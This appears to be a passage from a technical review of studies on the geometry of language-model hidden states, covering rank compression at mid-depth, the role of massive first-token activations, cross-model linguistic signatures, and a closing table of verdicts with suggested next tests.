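| Covariance, states centred | 99.970% | 23.2 |
| Rank of the states themselves | 99.794% | 52.6 |
| Cosines, states centred first | 91.318% | 15.9 |
| Dot products, no centring | 85.714% | 7.6 |

The last percentage is exactly 12/14, which is what one would see if two of the 14 models never had an interior minimum and the other twelve always did. In that case, the exceptions would come from particular models rather than unusual prompts. The main analysis also sampled only five depths, three of them in the interior, so a minimum placed at random would be interior 60% of the time.

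Prompt length, tokenization, answer length and the average size of the states together explain 62% of the variance in the later rise, but only 5% of the variance in the depth of the minimum. The size of the rise therefore depends largely on how the prompt is built and how large the states are. The 5% figure is weaker evidence that the depth is stable than it looks, because these factors would also explain little of the variance if the depth varied at random.

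The compression may come mostly from the first token, since one very long state can make all of a prompt's states appear to lie along a single direction. If 100 tokens have states of length 10 at right angles to each other, the effective rank is about 99. Lengthening only the first state to 1,000 lowers it to about 1.1.

The depth of the rank minimum fits the explanation that massive activations cause it. In Qwen2.5-7B the minimum lies at a relative depth of about 0.11, which is the output of the fourth of 28 blocks. The MLP in that block is one of the two sublayers that write the model's massive activations, and sublayers in the last two blocks cancel them, which is where the rank should recover. The depth grid is coarse, so this match could be a coincidence, but other results also support the explanation. In three models measured at every layer, rewording the instructions and reordering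 or replacing the answers never moved the minimum. This is consistent with a minimum caused by the first token, which later text can't affect in a GPT-style model. In Pythia-410M the profile was nearly flat at initialization, as expected if massive activations develop during training.

If the analyst centres the states before computing cosines, the first token still influences the results. If the first state has length 10,000 and the prompt has 100 tokens, the average state has a length of about 100. Subtracting this average from an ordinary state of length 10 leaves a vector that points mostly away from the first token. The ordinary tokens then all have cosines of about 0.99 with one another, and normalizing their lengths afterwards doesn't change these cosines.

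Song and colleagues come closest to a direct check. They removed the states of the first tokens and other states with very large norms, and found that the effective number of directions rose slightly and then declined gradually, with no deep trough. Their sample included Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are also in the compression study. But they used long documents, a different measure of dimension, and no states from the last block, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Recomputing the covariance maps without the first token would largely settle the question.

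The later structure seems to depend more on the prompt. Replacing the answer options with placeholders left the compression in place but weakened the late covariance between options. The compressed layers stand out less clearly under intervention. Keeping only the strongest quarter of the token directions near the minimum disrupted the later comparison of answers, but Gaussian noise of the same size disrupted it slightly more. Disruption peaked within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 settings.

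In pre-norm models, the dip develops during training. If massive activations cause it, it should be much shallower in peri-norm and output-norm models, which had far smaller activations in controlled runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

### Family resemblance

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 models from 10 families. The models included transformers such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, as well as Mamba and RWKV-7, which don't use standard attention. The models were given 7,700 artificial sentences that varied in 12 linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause and the frequency of particular words.

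For each layer, Jalouzot and colleagues took the state of the last token and measured the distance between every pair of sentences. They then predicted that distance from the sentences' features:

predicted distance = √(fᵀWf)

Here f lists how much the two sentences differ on each feature, and W is a matrix of learned weights. To find a feature's importance, they scrambled its values and recorded how much the predictions worsened. A layer's linguistic signature is the set of these importances for all features. They compared models of different depths using a method that can stretch one model's sequence of signatures to match another's. This avoids assuming that similar processing happens at the same relative depth.

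Models in the same family had similar signatures. When Jalouzot and colleagues predicted the similarity of two models from their properties, release date mattered most, followed by family. Architecture class (transformer, state-space model or recurrent network) added little.

These results don't show that design has little effect. Any two models that differ in class also differ in family, so class can explain little once the analysis includes family. Class is also not the same as layout. Mamba and RWKV-7 also add updates to a residual stream and are usually described as normalizing the input of each block, so most of the sample shares pre-norm regardless of class. Release date stands in for many design choices, and Jalouzot and colleagues name the type of normalization as one of them. Release date, the strongest predictor, may therefore include part of any effect of layout.

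Of the families listed, only OLMo 2 has a clearly different normalization placement, but it also has its own data and tokenizer. An informal test would be to check whether OLMo 2 differs more from Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 than those two differ from each other. Even a clear result would only show which features separate sentences at each layer, and two models could agree on that and still have very different step lengths and turning angles.

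### Verdicts

"Pre-norm" in the second column includes families for which this is the usual description and the study itself doesn't confirm it.

| Reported regularity | Layouts sampled | Verdict | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three phases of similarity (Pandey and colleagues) | pre-norm | learned within pre-norm; may come from the first token | remove the first token and the final normalization |
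| More turning on reasoning prompts (Pandey and colleagues) | pre-norm | undecided; some figures conflict | measure each token separately, with prompts of equal length |
| Rising similarity with depth (Fernando and Guitchounts) | pre-norm; Gemma 2 data not shown | explained by layout | compare the shape of the curve with an untrained copy |
| Rising speed with depth (Fernando and Guitchounts) | pre-norm; Gemma 2 data not shown | learned within pre-norm | publish the Gemma 2 curve and its gains |
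| Looping coordinates (Fernando and Guitchounts) | pre-norm | explained by layout, since a random walk loops as often | replace the updates with random ones |
| Lengths in a thin shell (Guda) | mostly pre-norm | undecided; the stated cause fails under pre-norm | compare the spread with untrained copies |
| Common region for trained models (Song and colleagues) | pre-norm | learned within pre-norm | add OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 |
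| Compression at mid-depth (*How Language Models Compress and Compare*) | pre-norm, serial and parallel | learned within pre-norm; probably due to the first token | recompute without the first token |
| Size of the later rise (*How Language Models Compress and Compare*) | pre-norm, serial and parallel | undecided; depends heavily on the prompt and state length | match prompts for length and format |
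| Similar signatures within families (Jalouzot and colleagues) | mostly pre-norm; OLMo 2 is output-norm | undecided | train one family's recipe under two layouts |
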